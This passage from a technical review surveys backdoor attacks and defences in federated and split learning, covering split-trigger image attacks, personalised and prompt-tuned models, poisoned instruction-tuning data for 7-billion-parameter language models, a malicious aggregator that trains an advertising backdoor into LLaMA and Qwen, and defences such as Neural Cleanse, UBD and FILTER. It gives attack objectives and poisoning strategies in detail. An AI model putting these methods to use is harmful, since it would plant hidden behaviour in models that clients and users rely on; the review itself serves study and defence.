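DBA normally places its bars only a few pixels apart. Lian and colleagues moved the same bars to the four corners of the image and repeated the comparison. The table shows how much splitting the trigger changed ASR with the same four attackers, at the end of the attack and after 100 honest rounds.

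| Dataset and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 → −9.6 points | +7.1 → +16.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 → −16.5 points | +5.8 → +10.0 points |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.2 → −7.0 points | +6.8 → +18.5 points |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), ResNet-18 | −1.2 → −1.3 points | +1.5 → +2.6 points |

In the corner layout, the split trigger beat the whole one in every run in the table. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, bars 8 pixels apart gave an intermediate result, a gain of 3.8 points after the honest rounds. Moving the bars to the corners raised the split attack's later ASR by 28.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for the whole trigger.

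Lian and colleagues do not establish the cause, but it may be a mismatch between the triggers used in training and at inference. Convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the bars are close together, a client trains on one bar surrounded by ordinary background, but at inference the same neighbourhood also contains other bars. When the bars are in the corners, each has similar surroundings in training and at inference, so the full trigger acts like four of the training triggers at once. Attackers that train on the whole pattern avoid this mismatch in both layouts, which would explain why they gain so little from changing the layout.

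Four nearly separate triggers could also help the backdoor persist, because training by honest clients that weakens one may leave the others working. This is consistent with the split attack's lead growing after the attackers stopped.

Xie and colleagues found the opposite in their one-time attacks: bars in the four corners had a low ASR on all three image datasets. They suggested that the bars were too far apart for the model to recognise as one trigger, but the model does not need to do so if the pieces work separately. The schedule may matter more, because Xie and colleagues' clients each sent one amplified update, whereas Lian and colleagues' clients sent ordinary updates over many rounds. Lian and colleagues did not test the corner layout with one-time attacks, so the disagreement is unresolved. In their tests of the corner layout on small CNNs, splitting also reduced ASR at the end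 of the attack by about 63 points, and they did not repeat those runs with more local training.

### What tests on the whole trigger can miss

A defence could remove the full pattern's effect but still leave a single piece of it working. Lian and colleagues examined 15 published papers that use DBA to test attacks or defences, and none reported results for individual pieces.

They then looked for this failure by repairing backdoored CIFAR-10 models with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that sends inputs to the target class, then retrains the model to ignore it. The failure is possible in principle, but no repaired model combined a full-trigger ASR below 20% with a single piece that still worked at least half the time.

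The layout made a larger difference. The table shows the results for ResNet-18.

| Layout | Training trigger | ASR before repair | ASR after repair | Best single piece after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close together | Whole | 87.0% | 20.9% | 1.3% |
| Close together | Pieces | 86.4% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Corners | Whole | 85.7% | 35.4% | 4.0% |
| Corners | Pieces | 92.7% | 58.4% | 11.2% |

Neural Cleanse worked well against DBA's usual trigger layout, but when the pieces were placed in the corners, more than half of the triggered inputs still activated the backdoor after the same repair. A study that used only the usual layout would therefore overestimate the defence. The four corner pieces still worked together even though each had become weak alone, so testing only individual pieces would have missed this backdoor. A thorough test needs the full trigger, its pieces and more than one layout.

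With equal numbers of attackers, tests by Lian and colleagues did not support the claim that splitting hides an attack from the server. They tested three defences that filter or reweight updates, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under these defences, whole-trigger attacks had an ASR of 9.4% to 27.7%, while split attacks had only 3.0% to 8.8%. The defences also accepted malicious updates from the split attack slightly less often. These tests used only the close layout, which was the less favourable one for splitting on CIFAR-10.

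### Other ways of dividing a trigger

According to Lian and colleagues, some later attacks give clients different parts of a graph or different time slices of an event recording, instead of different image patches. *DBA-DFL* (2025) applies DBA to networks in which clients exchange models directly, without a central server. The attackers' positions in these networks affect their success. Splitting a trigger also weakens each client's signal, so the attack may need more poisoned samples. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) addresses this problem with fractal patterns, which repeat at different scales.

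**Overlapping combinations.** Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, give each client a different combination of pieces. Their full combination backdoor attack (FCBA) uses every combination except none and all. With $m$ pieces, this requires

$$2^m-2$$

malicious clients, or 14 for four pieces and 62 for six. The table shows ASR 120 rounds after a one-time attack.

| Dataset | DBA, 4 attackers | FCBA, 14 attackers |
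|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.64% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.72% | 79.52% |
| GTSRB | 0.95% | 57.78% |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared FCBA with DBA using the same total number of trigger pixels. On MNIST, for example, each DBA client poisoned 21 images per batch and each FCBA client poisoned three. But FCBA's clients sent 14 amplified updates, compared with four from DBA's. In another test, spreading DBA's pixels over 14 rounds with the same four clients also made its backdoor more persistent, so the extra updates probably explain part of FCBA's lead.

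Lian and colleagues compared FCBA's combinations with the whole trigger, using 14 attackers and unamplified updates in both cases. After 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 9.1 points higher with the combinations than with the whole trigger. Increasing the number of attackers from one to 14, with the whole trigger, raised the ASR by 58.2 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding gains were 1.9 and 83.4 points.

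Combinations helped much less than extra attackers, but they helped in every run, even though the pieces were close together. On CIFAR-10, four attackers who each used two neighbouring pieces also kept 10 to 14 points more ASR than attackers with one piece each. Their ASR was about as high as with the whole trigger, though each used only half the pixels. Overlap may help because the model sees some of the pieces together during training, which would reduce the mismatch.

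**Choosing responsive clients.** *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents TFI, an attack that distributes a fractal pattern among clients. The pattern adds faint changes across many spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail. TFI varies the pattern's strength between clients instead of cutting it into pieces, so Lian and colleagues do not count it as an established split-trigger attack.

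TFI first estimates how strongly a client's model $f_i$ responds to the fractal pattern compared with an ordinary fixed trigger:

$$\text{SCC}(f_i)=\frac{\text{response to the fractal pattern}}{\text{response to the fixed trigger}}.$$

It then ranks clients by this ratio multiplied by their weight in the server's average, and uses the highest-ranked ones for the attack. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the data poisoned, ASR was 89.2%. It fell to 68.3% without this client selection and to 72.5% when a fixed trigger replaced the fractal one.

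The effect of client selection is hard to attribute to network structure, because clients in horizontal learning normally share one architecture and differ mainly in their data and training. The ranking also favours clients with more weight in the average, which increases the attacker's budget. The method has the server send test samples to every client to measure its response, which an attacker could not arrange without controlling the server.

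Wang, Shen and colleagues report the share of poisoned data but not the number of malicious clients, so their results do not show whether TFI beats DBA when both use the same number. A fair test would give the same clients a whole fixed trigger. The paper's conclusion also describes a different attack, with other components and a higher ASR on CIFAR-10, so the reported figures are less reliable.

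### Limits of the evidence against splitting

Lian and colleagues tested fixed patches on images, but not optimised triggers, natural objects, text, graphs or time-based triggers. Their main results come from a server that simply averages updates. Their results also may not apply to colluding parties in vertical learning, where attackers still supply their own parts of the input at inference.

Each comparison uses five paired runs. Even if all five favour the same side, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The corner, repair and 14-attacker tests are also exploratory, because the researchers added them after seeing the main results.

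It is clearer that adding attackers helps than how much it helps. The researchers chose the amount of local training to suit four attackers with the whole trigger and did not adjust it for a single attacker, which might have done better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with more than two passes through its data. The corner tests changed both the distance between the bars and their positions in the image, so it is unclear which change made splitting more effective.

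## Backdoors when only part of the model is shared or trained

The attacks on horizontal learning described so far assume that every client trains the complete model and then uses the averaged model. In many systems, clients may instead adapt the shared model to their own data, keep some layers private, or train only a small part of the network and keep its other parameters fixed. These designs give the attacker less control, but parameters that never change also give it a fixed target.

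### Personalised models

In personalised federated learning, each client has its own version of the model. The simplest method is local fine-tuning, in which a client trains the shared model a little longer on its own data. In FedRep, clients share the layers that extract features, and each trains a private final classifier, called the head.

Malicious clients can poison the shared part of the model, but they cannot interfere with an honest client's fine-tuning or private layers. Fine-tuning uses clean data, so it could make the model stop responding to the trigger. A private head could also block the backdoor because it has never been trained on triggered inputs.

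Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, designed an attack called PFedBA to survive personalisation. In the first attack round, the attacker optimises the trigger on the shared model, much as A3FL does. Lyu and colleagues call this loss alignment. The new part is gradient alignment, which the attacker repeats in every attack round:

$$\min_\delta \sum_{(x,y)} \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus\delta),\tau)-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big\rVert_2.$$

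Here $f_\theta$ is the shared model, $\delta$ is the trigger and $\tau$ is the target class. The malicious clients then train on a mixture of clean and triggered samples as usual.

Gradient alignment should help because a fine-tuning step moves the parameters against the main task's gradient $g_{\text{main}}$. If the backdoor's gradient is $g_{\text{bd}}$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, the step changes the backdoor's loss by about

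$$-\eta\, g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{bd}}.$$

For example, if $g_{\text{main}}$ is (0.4, 0.2) and $g_{\text{bd}}$ is (−0.3, 0.1), their dot product is −0.10, so clean training raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. If a different trigger changes $g_{\text{bd}}$ to (0.3, 0.1), the dot product is 0.14, and clean training strengthens the backdoor.

However, the main task's gradients are close to zero once a model is well trained. Matching them then mostly means making the backdoor's gradient small too, which happens when the model already confidently assigns triggered inputs to the target class. So the two kinds of alignment may have similar effects at that stage.

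Lyu and colleagues tested 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and selected ten clients at random in each round. The table gives ASR averaged over the honest clients' personalised models. This ASR apparently counts inputs from the target class, since an unattacked model scored about 10% on Fashion-MNIST. N-BaIoT consists of network traffic from internet-connected devices.

| Dataset | Ordinary poisoning, local fine-tuning | PFedBA, local fine-tuning | Ordinary poisoning, private head | PFedBA, private head |
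|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.6% | 97.4% | 29.1% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 98.7% | 59.8% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 100.0% | 84.9% | 99.9% |
| N-BaIoT | 92.7% | 100.0% | 61.0% | 100.0% |

Fine-tuning is an unreliable defence, because even ordinary poisoning mostly survived it on CIFAR-100 and N-BaIoT. The amount of fine-tuning does not explain the differences between datasets, since clients made five passes through their data on CIFAR-100 but only one on Fashion-MNIST, where the backdoor did much worse. The table covers only personalised models, so a low figure could mean that fine-tuning erased the backdoor or that averaging had already weakened it.

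PFedBA probably works against models with a private head because the shared layers produce the target class's features for triggered inputs. Each honest client has already trained its head on clean data to assign those features to the target class.

Gradient alignment contributed less to surviving fine-tuning than the argument for it suggests. On Fashion-MNIST with local fine-tuning and no defence, ASR was still 97.3% without gradient alignment. Loss alignment mattered far more under pFedMe, a method that penalises personalised models for moving away from the shared one. Removing loss alignment under pFedMe cut ASR from 98.8% to 23.9%. On CIFAR-10 with local fine-tuning, removing either kind of alignment lowered ASR from 98.7% to 91.8%.

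Gradient alignment was more useful when the server filtered updates. For pFedMe on Fashion-MNIST under the FLAME defence, the attack success rate was 98.8% with gradient alignment and 10.6% without it. Gradient alignment may therefore help mainly by making malicious updates look normal.

All these versions of PFedBA still poison training. The optimised trigger might also work fairly well on a clean model, since on Fashion-MNIST it covers a 10×10 square in the centre of a 28×28 image.

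### Frozen feature extractors

*Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) attacks a form of federated transfer learning in which the server first trains a network on public data, then freezes the layers that extract features. Clients train only the classification layers on their private data, and the server averages these layers as in ordinary horizontal federated learning.

A malicious client can alter its own samples and classifier, but not the feature extractor $\phi$. This could stop a backdoor before the classifier has a chance to learn it. If

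$$\phi(x\oplus\delta)=\phi(x),$$

the classifier receives the same vector with and without the trigger, and no choice of weights can make it give different answers. Arazzi and colleagues expect a frozen extractor to discard most traditional triggers, because it learned to detect only the patterns that were useful on the public data.

Their attack, FB-FTL, puts the trigger where the extractor already responds. It finds the place with Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image influenced a prediction. The extractor produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a grid showing where in the image it detected pattern $k$. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average effect on the score $y^c$ of class $c$, then adds the maps together:

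$$a_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad I=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_k A^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The attacker replaces the parts of the image where $I$ exceeds a threshold.

It then optimises the new pixels by minimising

$$1-\cos\big(g_{\text{trig}},\,g_{\tau}\big).$$

Here $g_{\text{trig}}$ is the gradient for triggered images labelled as the target class, and $g_\tau$ is the gradient for genuine target-class images from the public data. FB-FTL matches the backdoor's gradient only to that of the target class, which condenses features of that class into the trigger. PFedBA instead matches it to the gradient of the whole main task. For text, FB-FTL uses SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

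The main experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious, and a poisoning rate of 1%. Across nine image and text datasets, three of them medical, the attack reached an average ASR of about 80% and a maximum of 96.7%. ASR here is calculated over all triggered samples.

The trigger replaces the parts of the image that identify the original object with features of the target class, so even a classifier trained without a backdoor might choose that class. Arazzi and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger can alter an image's main content. They also test a version that penalises visible changes.

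The malicious client also needs the public data and the extractor's internal feature maps, a level of access that Arazzi and colleagues describe as a worst case. The trigger's position depends on the image, so the attacker has to edit each input digitally and could not just put a sticker on an object.

### Shared prompts

Clients can train even less of the model by sharing only a prompt. This is possible with CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder that give a picture and its description similar vectors. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a frog" and "a photo of a truck". In federated prompt tuning, clients replace the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors $P$ and send only these to the server. The score for class $c$ is

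$$s_c(x;P)=\cos\big(f_I(x),\,f_T(c;P)\big),$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the frozen image and text encoders.

The prompt appears only on the text side, so a malicious client can change how the model represents the word "truck" but not how it encodes a picture. The client also has few parameters in which to store a backdoor, and the server averages them with the other clients' parameters.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowFPT*, get around these limits by having the trigger do most of the work. Before federated training begins, the attacker optimises a patch on the frozen encoders by minimising

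$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\cos(f_I(x\oplus\delta),z_\tau)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{l\in K}\big(1-\cos(h_l(x\oplus\delta),\mu_l)\big)\Big].$$

The first term moves the triggered image's vector towards the text vector $z_\tau$ for the target class. The second moves the triggered image's output $h_l$ at each image-encoder layer $l$ in the set $K$ towards $\mu_l$, the layer's average output over real target-class images. In each round, the malicious client refits the patch to the current shared prompt, trains its own prompt on clean and triggered images, and uploads only the prompt.

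For example, a picture of a frog might have a similarity of 0.30 to "frog" and 0.20 to "truck". If the patch changes these to 0.25 and 0.24, the model still classifies the picture as "frog", but a poisoned prompt now has to raise the similarity to "truck" by only just over 0.01, instead of just over 0.10.

Freezing the encoders also removes one source of trigger mismatch. When only the text prompts are trained, the same triggered image produces the same image vector during training and at inference, so the attacker only has to account for changes in the prompts.

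Zhai and colleagues ran their tests with 20 clients, one of them malicious, and every client took part in all 20 rounds. They measured ASR only on triggered test images from outside the target class. Each result in the table is a mean across plain averaging and eight defences. The datasets contain photographs of objects, flowers and human actions, respectively.

| Dataset | ASR, best older attack | ASR, ShadowFPT | Main-task accuracy, best older attack | Main-task accuracy, ShadowFPT |
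|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 19.81% | 90.36% | 88.49% | 87.67% |
| Oxford Flowers | 38.07% | 98.93% | 66.63% | 60.85% |
| UCF101 | 25.06% | 99.98% | 68.02% | 65.87% |

These results come from a version of the attack that also uses public ImageNet photographs to optimise the patch. With only the malicious client's own images, ASR on Caltech101 was still 84.28%. The attack also worked when clients trained prompts for the image encoder.

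Without a defence, the older attacks are stronger than the averages suggest. Under plain averaging, A3FL reached 60.93% and ShadowFPT 98.30% across all datasets and prompt types. PFedBA was the strongest older attack on UCF101, but its success with personalised models did not carry over to shared prompts.

Zhai and colleagues also applied the optimised patch without poisoning the prompts. The results are for Caltech101, again averaged over the nine ways of combining prompts.

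| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random patch | 21.32% |
| Optimised patch, no poisoning | 49.75% |
| Full ShadowFPT | 90.36% |

More than half of the full attack's success therefore needs no backdoor. Poisoning accounts for at most about 41 points, and probably less, because the run without poisoning also left out the step that refits the patch to the current prompt.

### Poisoned text on honest clients

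Language models are usually too large for clients to train in full, so many systems use low-rank adapters (LoRA). The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and clients train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 4, then $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows. Clients train and send 32,768 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

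*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case in which every client is honest. Instruction tuning trains a language model on example requests and answers, which clients may collect from public or crowd-sourced datasets. An attacker can poison those datasets but controls no clients. Updates from clients with clean data could dilute the backdoor.

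The study treats the backdoor as a signal that adds up across clients. It divides the update from a client with poisoned data into three parts:

$$\Delta_k\approx(1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}+\epsilon_k.$$

The backdoor parts $\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}$ point in a similar direction for all affected clients, so they reinforce one another in the average, whereas the random parts $\epsilon_k$ tend to cancel. To estimate the backdoor direction $\hat v$, the researchers subtract the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients and scale the result to length 1. The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) then compares the part of the combined update $\Delta$ along this direction with the rest:

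$$\text{BSNR}=\frac{\lVert \text{proj}_{\hat v}\Delta\rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta-\text{proj}_{\hat v}\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose four of ten clients each contribute 0.5 in the backdoor direction and the others contribute nothing in that direction. The average contribution in that direction is 0.2. If the rest of the combined update has length 1, the ratio is 0.04.

Zhao, Hu and Liu fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters on question-answering data, using ten clients and rank-4 adapters. One trigger was the ordinary word "Firstly", and the other used meaningless letter strings such as "tq". When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the models gave the attacker's chosen output for between 92.8% and 99.5% of questions containing the trigger (the attack success rate, or ASR).

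The distribution of poisoned data across clients appears to matter as much as its quantity. When one client had 10% poisoned data and the others had none, ASR was below 1%. With four such clients, 4% of all the data was poisoned and ASR exceeded 60%. But poisoning only 2% of all the data, spread evenly over all ten clients, gave an ASR above 70%.

BSNR rose early in training, peaked and then fell. The fall is expected, because poisoned samples produce little error once the model has learned the trigger. The peak was highest when about half of the clients had poisoned data, but the attack success rate (ASR) kept rising as that share grew. Zhao, Hu and Liu explain that the estimate of the backdoor direction gets worse when few clean clients remain. BSNR is therefore an imperfect guide to attack success, and a server could not calculate it without already knowing which clients were affected.

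Two of the three defences tested in the paper, Krum and FreqFed, kept ASR close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat.

### Why averaging adapters changes the backdoor

Low-rank adapters complicate the idea that signals simply add up. The server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, but the model uses their product. For two clients, the average of their products is

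$$\tfrac12\,(B_1A_1+B_2A_2),$$

whereas the product of their averages is

$$\tfrac14\,(B_1A_1+B_1A_2+B_2A_1+B_2A_2).$$

The second expression gives each client's own update only half as much weight and adds two combinations that neither client trained.

Suppose each factor is a single number and their product measures how strongly the model responds to a trigger. The first client has learned the backdoor, with $B_1=2$ and $A_1=3$, so its product is 6. The table shows what happens when the server combines this client's factors with those of four possible second clients.

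| Second client's $B_2$ and $A_2$ | Second client's product | Average of products | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 and −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 and −3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the backdoor needs a response of 2.5, averaging the products would preserve it in every row, but averaging the factors preserves it only in the second. In the first three rows, the second client's model does not respond to the trigger, yet $A_2$ determines whether the backdoor works in the shared model. In the last row, both clients have equally strong backdoors, and averaging the factors removes them completely.

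The gap between the two methods is

$$\tfrac14\,(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2).$$

In practice, the mismatch is usually much smaller than in these examples, because clients start each round from the same factors. It grows if clients train longer between rounds and their factors move further apart. It disappears if every client uses the same fixed $A$ and trains only $B$. It also affects honest learning, so it does not protect specifically against backdoors. The high ASR in the rank-4 experiments suggests that the mismatch was too small to prevent the backdoor from being implanted there.

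### A malicious aggregator without client data

A malicious server can avoid this problem by poisoning the model after it has averaged the adapters. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the server trains the final model once more just before releasing it, so no later honest rounds can weaken the backdoor. The aim is to make the model advertise, for example by recommending a particular clinic when a patient adds "Can you suggest a clinic?" to a medical question.

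The server can change every parameter it sends out, but it has no client data. Training on unsuitable text could make the model's ordinary answers worse and expose the attack. The server therefore uses the clients' updates to reconstruct similar text:

1. **Recovering words.** The gradient of a layer's weights combines the vectors that entered the layer. The server takes the space $S$ spanned by the gradient in the first attention layer and measures how far each word's embedding $E(v)$ lies from it:

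$$d(v)=\lVert E(v)-\text{proj}_S E(v)\rVert_2.$$

A small distance suggests that the word appeared in the client's text.

2. **Writing examples.** The recovered words have no order, so another language model uses them to write plausible questions and answers, with and without the advertisement.
3. **Poisoning.** The server fine-tunes the final model on a mixture of both kinds.

The table compares sources of poisoning data for LLaMA-3.1-8B fully fine-tuned on a medical dataset. ASR is the share of answers to triggered questions that contain the advertisement. Another language model scored the answers to ordinary questions out of 10.

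| Poisoning data | ASR | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 7.69 |
| Invented by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| The clients' real data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Reconstructed from updates | 95% | 7.41 |

The attack worked almost as well with reconstructed data as with real data. It also reached an ASR of at least 98% in four tests with secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates.

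Zhu, Dai and colleagues describe the attack's success as nearly 100%, but it varied with the model and the size of the adapter.

| Model and dataset | Full fine-tuning | Adapter, rank 1,024 | Adapter, rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medical | 95% | 93% | 75% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mental health | 100% | 93% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, mental health | 75% | 92% | 95% |

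The researchers suggest that smaller adapters have less capacity to absorb the backdoor. This fits the LLaMA results, but on the mental-health data Qwen's ASR rose as the adapter shrank. Both adapters are also far larger than the rank-4 ones in the instruction-tuning study. Zhu, Dai and colleagues found ranks of 256 or below hard to train with federated averaging, so their results provide little evidence about the small adapters that other systems use.

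Clients can weaken this backdoor by fine-tuning the model they receive. On the medical dataset, ASR fell from 95% to 80% after 20 training steps, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100. Each step used five question-and-answer pairs, so 500 clean examples removed most of the backdoor. PFedBA's backdoor survived personalisation much better, but its attackers optimised the trigger and poisoned the model over many rounds. Here, the server used an ordinary phrase as the trigger and trained the backdoor into the model once.

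## Detecting and removing backdoors in federated and split training

A defender can use only the information that its position in the protocol provides.

| Defender | Can inspect | Cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Active party (vertical) | All parties' embeddings, the labels, the losses and the top model | Passive parties' raw features and bottom models |
| Averaging server (horizontal) | Each client's update, unless encryption hides it | Clients' data |
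| Server in three-part split learning | Its own layers, and the embeddings and gradients that pass through them | Inputs, labels, and the client's first and last layers |
| Client in split learning | Its own data and layers, and the gradients and outputs it gets back | The server's layers and other clients' data |

### Searching for a trigger in embeddings

For each class $c$, Neural Cleanse, the repair method tested earlier on split triggers, looks for a small change to the input that sends every image to that class. It optimises a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that sets where the pattern goes:

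$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\otimes x+m\otimes p),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The last term keeps the mask small. If changing 16 pixels is enough to make the model classify any image as "truck", while every other class needs about a hundred, "truck" is probably the target class of a backdoor.

An active party cannot search the raw features this way, because it has neither the features nor the bottom models. It could search the embeddings, but the size of a change is less informative there because embedding elements have no fixed maximum, so changing a single element can push even a clean model to any class. If raising one element by 1 moves the score 0.1 points towards "truck", raising it by 80 cancels an 8-point lead for "frog". The active party could restrict the search to values seen in training, but a trigger that covers few pixels can still change many elements of the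 embedding.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested a newer trigger-search method, BTI-DBF, on embeddings in a two-party setting. On CIFAR-10, it cut VILLAIN's attack success rate (ASR) from 99.82% to 17.85% and label replacement's from 94.10% to 40.76%. Under VILLAIN, it also lowered main-task accuracy by nearly 7 points. They attribute these results to the fact that the defender cannot retrain the bottom models along with the top model. Their BTI-DBF figures for CINIC-10 and ImageNette are identical to two decimal places, including the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copying error.

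### UBD: estimating the trigger from stored embeddings

Chen, Xiang and colleagues' own method, Universal Backdoor Defense (UBD), estimates the trigger from embeddings that the active party stored during training. The active party also needs clean validation data, for which they set aside 5% of the training samples. After training, it carries out these steps for each class $c$:

1. It selects the training samples that have this label and that the model classifies correctly.
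2. It divides their embeddings into two clusters and treats the smaller one, $S_c$, as poisoned, because attackers usually poison few samples.
3. It subtracts the average embedding of the class's validation samples, $V_c$, from the average of the smaller cluster to get a candidate trigger:

$$\hat\delta_c=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i\in S_c}e_i-\frac{1}{|V_c|}\sum_{j\in V_c}e_j.$$

4. It adds the candidate to validation embeddings from other classes and measures how many the model then assigns to class $c$.

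The class with the highest rate is the suspected target. For example, if the attacker's trigger adds 0.8 to one element of some trucks' embeddings, and the smaller cluster contains only those trucks, the subtraction leaves about 0.8 in that element and about zero elsewhere.

The active party then leaves the bottom models unchanged and retrains the top model to give validation samples their true labels, whether or not they contain the candidate trigger. A penalty keeps the averages and variances inside the top model close to their values from training, which helps protect main-task accuracy.

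The table compares UBD with DP-SGD, a method that clips gradients and adds random noise to them. Each cell gives the results with no defence, with DP-SGD and with UBD.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR: none / noise / UBD | Main-task accuracy: none / noise / UBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Label replacement | 94.10% / 16.76% / 1.71% | 73.50% / 67.68% / 76.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 99.82% / 22.60% / 1.35% | 82.50% / 77.81% / 82.46% |
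| NUS-WIDE | Label replacement | 95.88% / 2.75% / 4.90% | 87.10% / 73.93% / 84.19% |
| NUS-WIDE | VILLAIN | 99.99% / 99.99% / 2.22% | 85.82% / 87.39% / 85.57% |
| CINIC-10 | Label replacement | 88.20% / 47.53% / 10.84% | 61.12% / 60.66% / 65.55% |
| CINIC-10 | VILLAIN | 99.93% / 99.95% / 5.74% | 75.16% / 57.90% / 71.68% |
| ImageNette | Label replacement | 93.85% / 87.18% / 0.00% | 59.69% / 61.34% / 61.38% |
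| ImageNette | VILLAIN | 99.98% / 99.82% / 0.00% | 73.24% / 69.31% / 72.23% |

UBD sharply reduced the attack success rate in every test and lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points. Accuracy rose on three datasets under label replacement, probably because retraining on clean data repaired some of the damage from the attack.

It is less clear that the estimated trigger causes the drop in ASR. For VILLAIN on CINIC-10, ASR fell to 5.74% even though the clustering flagged 53.10% of the poisoned samples and 44.49% of the clean ones, which is barely better than chance. Retraining on clean embeddings may explain much of the drop, but Chen, Xiang and colleagues did not test retraining without the candidate trigger.

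UBD also relies on validation data that the active party cannot fully check, because the attacker supplies part of every embedding. It always selects the class with the highest rate as the target, so it would report a target class even in a model with no backdoor.

### FILTER: training a second top model

FILTER, Hu and colleagues' defence, is designed to produce a clean top model before training ends. In their tests, they ran the first 85 of 100 passes through the data without a defence, so an attacker could implant a backdoor. The active party then applied two filters to every batch.

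The embedding filter targets attacks such as BASL, in which the attacker sends nearly the same vector for many samples. Among samples with the same label, the active party groups nearly identical embeddings from one party, then assigns random labels to the samples in the largest group.

The loss filter relies on a backdoored model classifying triggered samples very confidently, which makes their loss unusually low:

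1. The active party creates a second top model with random parameters. It trains this model on the 15% of each batch with the highest loss in the old model, since few of these samples should be poisoned.
2. In later passes, it gives each sample the score

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\ell_{\text{old}}(i)}{|\ell_{\text{old}}(i)-\ell_{\text{new}}(i)|}$$

and trains the new model on the highest-scoring samples, gradually raising their share to about 90%.

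3. In the last two passes, it also trains the new model on the lowest-scoring samples with shuffled labels, to break any remaining link between the trigger and the target class.

For example, a triggered sample might have a loss of 0.01 in the old model and 2.01 in the new one, which gives a score of 0.005. An ordinary sample with losses of 0.05 and 0.15 scores 0.5. After training, the active party uses only the new model.

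The attackers in these tests knew some true labels and poisoned 3% of the data. Each cell shows the two-party result first without FILTER, then with it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ASR | CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy | CINIC-10, ASR | CINIC-10, main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 91.0% → 10.5% | 72.3% → 70.7% | 93.6% → 3.9% | 58.1% → 56.5% |
| BASL | 94.0% → 0.2% | 72.6% → 69.5% | 93.7% → 0.1% | 57.8% → 56.2% |
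| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 73.1% → 23.3% | 71.9% → 70.2% | 93.6% → 32.3% | 58.1% → 56.5% |
| Overwriting trigger | 88.7% → 17.4% | 72.4% → 71.4% | 92.9% → 9.4% | 57.2% → 57.0% |

Both filters matter. Without the embedding filter, BASL's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 84.86%, and without the final step of the loss filter, VILLAIN's was 55.13%. FILTER is weakest against BadVFL, cutting that attack's ASR on MNIST only from 45.9% to 27.3%. Hu and colleagues explain that the loss filter works less well when the model has not learned the backdoor strongly. BadVFL's CINIC-10 results are also uncertain, because three of the four figures match VILLAIN's to two decimal places.

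FILTER's results on Bank Marketing are less impressive than they look. The attack success rate was 0.0% for all four attacks, but main-task accuracy was always 88.1% or 88.2%, and nearly nine in ten customers in this dataset declined the bank's offer. A model that always predicted "no" would produce similar figures if the attacker's target were "yes".

Hu and colleagues also tested four and eight parties. With eight parties and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FILTER kept ASR at or below 23.03%. VILLAIN reached 90.56% without a defence, whereas Liu and colleagues measured only 7.85% for it with four passive parties. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' test had true labels, which supports the explanation that poor label inference, and not just dilution, caused VILLAIN's low ASR in Liu and colleagues' test.

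### Limiting what gradients reveal

The active party can also make label inference harder by adding noise to gradients or sparsifying them. These methods do not detect poisoned samples, and they affect honest parties' training as well as the attacker's.

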